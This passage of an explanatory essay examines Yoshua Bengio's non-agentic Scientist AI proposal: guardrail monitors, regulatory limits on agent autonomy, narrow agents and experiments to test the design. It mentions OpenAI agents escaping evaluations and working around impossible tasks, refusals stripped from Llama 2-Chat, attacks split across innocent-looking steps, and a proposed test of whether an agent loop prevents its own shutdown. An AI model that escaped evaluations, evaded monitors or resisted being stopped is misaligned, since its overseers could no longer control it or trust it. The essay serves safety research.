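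A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests has something like a preference of its own, which persists when a user objects. The Scientist AI's predictor would have no such preference, so it would be less likely to resist legitimate correction, but the predictor itself would also never resist a dictator. Existing refusals are not much of an obstacle to a dictator either, since researchers removed them cheaply from Llama 2-Chat. Still, who controls a system is especially important when the system can't resist anyone.

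The harms that the guardrail must prevent could include an extreme concentration of power, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example. But an owner who wanted such power would leave it off the list. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks, and they call for legislation and international treaties. Misuse is therefore a counterexample to the broad claim that removing agency would keep AI under human control, but not to the narrower claim that it would stop the system itself from resisting.

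### If rivals build agents anyway

A safe design protects nobody if companies ignore it, and they have strong commercial reasons to build agents. When Wiblin raised this problem, Bengio pointed to the planned guardrail for other companies' agents and to the agents LawZero itself would build in the longer term.

Bengio thinks it is much easier to persuade companies to adopt a guardrail than a new way of training, because they can add a guardrail to the systems they already have. He thinks competition leaves companies with too little attention for other methods, an even greater shortage than money. But companies also have to use the guardrail everywhere, and OpenAI did not use its monitoring software on the evaluations from which its agents escaped.

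According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, which is a demanding standard for a small non-profit. Bengio hopes for hundreds of millions of dollars from governments, mainly to show that the idea works, and expects a full-scale system trained from scratch to cost billions. A weaker guardrail would still catch some harms that are easier to recognise than to plan, such as deleting a live database. It would probably do worse against an agent that spread an attack over hundreds of innocent-looking steps.

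Rivals might also pull ahead because their agents can learn by experiment. Bengio replies that a predictor can calculate which experiment would be most informative without having the goal of learning the result. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If a test has a 50% chance of a positive result under both, it can't help distinguish between them. If the chance is 90% under one theory and 10% under the other, the test provides about 0.53 bits of information, roughly half of what is needed to settle the question. A human scientist could then run the better test. Bengio accepts that a system that chose experiments and pursued the information on its own would be an agent.

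He expects a Scientist AI to be at least as capable as an ordinary model trained on the same data, because a model that learns causes should cope better when circumstances change. If he is right, companies would have a selfish reason to adopt the design, and the objection about rivals would be much weaker. Nobody has published a comparison that tests this.

### Limiting agency instead of removing it

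If removing agency altogether costs too much, regulators could limit it. Boddy and Joseph present their measures of agency as a way to reduce the risks that concern Bengio while keeping some of the benefits of agents. They suggest four uses for the measures:

| Tool | How it would work | Their comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests | Before release, developers show that an agent stays controllable and within its agency limit under attack | Crash tests for cars and stress tests for banks |
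| Limits by field | Sensitive uses get lower limits, even for very capable systems | The risk tiers of the EU's AI Act |
| Insurance | Premiums rise with an agent's agency and the sensitivity of its work, unless the developer adds safeguards | Car insurers' support for airbags |
| Ceilings | Nobody may develop or deploy an agent above a set level | Emission standards and limits on nuclear material |

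The limits could differ for each part of agency. In critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph would allow an agent little independence and only weak preferences of its own, but a lot of persistence, so that it does its job reliably. A research assistant could have more independence. The infrastructure example is slightly worrying, since persistence led OpenAI's agents to look for ways around impossible tasks. That design is safe only if the agent also persists in asking for permission.

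All four tools depend on measures that Boddy and Joseph say still need testing. A ceiling would be hard to enforce if customers could make an approved model more persistent by adding scaffolding. Used alone, it would also restrict harmless systems, such as a very persistent chess engine. A limit that became stricter as capability and affordances increased would make more sense.

Insurance could start with less exact measurements, because an insurer can adjust its prices as claims come in. That should work for common accidents such as lost data. It would work poorly for a catastrophe, because there would be no earlier claims to learn from and the damage could cost more than any insurer can pay.

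Another option is to keep the agency but narrow the capability. Bengio and colleagues think people might safely operate an agent that can only drive a car or run a drug-discovery robot. Developers could train it on data for that one task, or use a general model to teach a smaller one only what the task requires. They could also restrict its actions to the same field and use a Scientist AI as an extra check. Bengio and colleagues still see some risk, partly because several narrow agents might work together in unintended ways.

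Narrow agents could do much of the work that companies want done, such as moving boxes around a warehouse. The approach is less suitable for programming, because an agent that can write code can affect almost anything that runs on a computer. Unfortunately, coding agents are among the products in greatest demand.

### Experiments that could decide the rest

These objections don't rule out a highly capable predictor without goals. Experiments are needed to test whether LawZero's method can produce one and whether it would remain safe inside a larger system.

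Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models (fewer than 10 billion weights) from scratch and compare their honesty and capability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would adapt a larger existing model and measure whether deception falls as the adaptation continues. LawZero has already found that most of the open models it tried do worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks. A fair comparison would therefore need a second copy of the model that received the same amount of ordinary training.

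These experiments would test honesty, which is only part of the dispute. Other experiments could address the objections more directly:

| Question | Experiment | Result that would count against the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the predictor choose answers for their effects? | Ask about fixed facts while changing what people will do with the answer | The answers change although the facts do not |
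| Does more computation make hidden agency more likely? | Repeat this test on models of several sizes | The changes become larger or more consistent as the models grow |
| Can it judge the effects of its own forecasts? | Show randomly chosen forecasts to different groups in a small market or game, and compare the results with its "if" answers | The "if" answers are much less accurate than its ordinary predictions |
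| Does a loop built on it resist control? | Give the loop a long task, order it to stop, and leave it a way to prevent this | It interferes as often as an ordinary agent that is equally good at the task |

In the forecasting experiment, the researchers could not simply keep whichever predictor performed best, because that would break consequence invariance.

The test with several model sizes would be the most informative, because Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to bring the predictor closer to honest answers, while their critics fear it will bring more agency. A good result from small models alone would not resolve this disagreement, since they may be too weak to pursue a hidden goal. The researchers would also need to test models that are at least capable enough to work out how to influence the people reading their answers.
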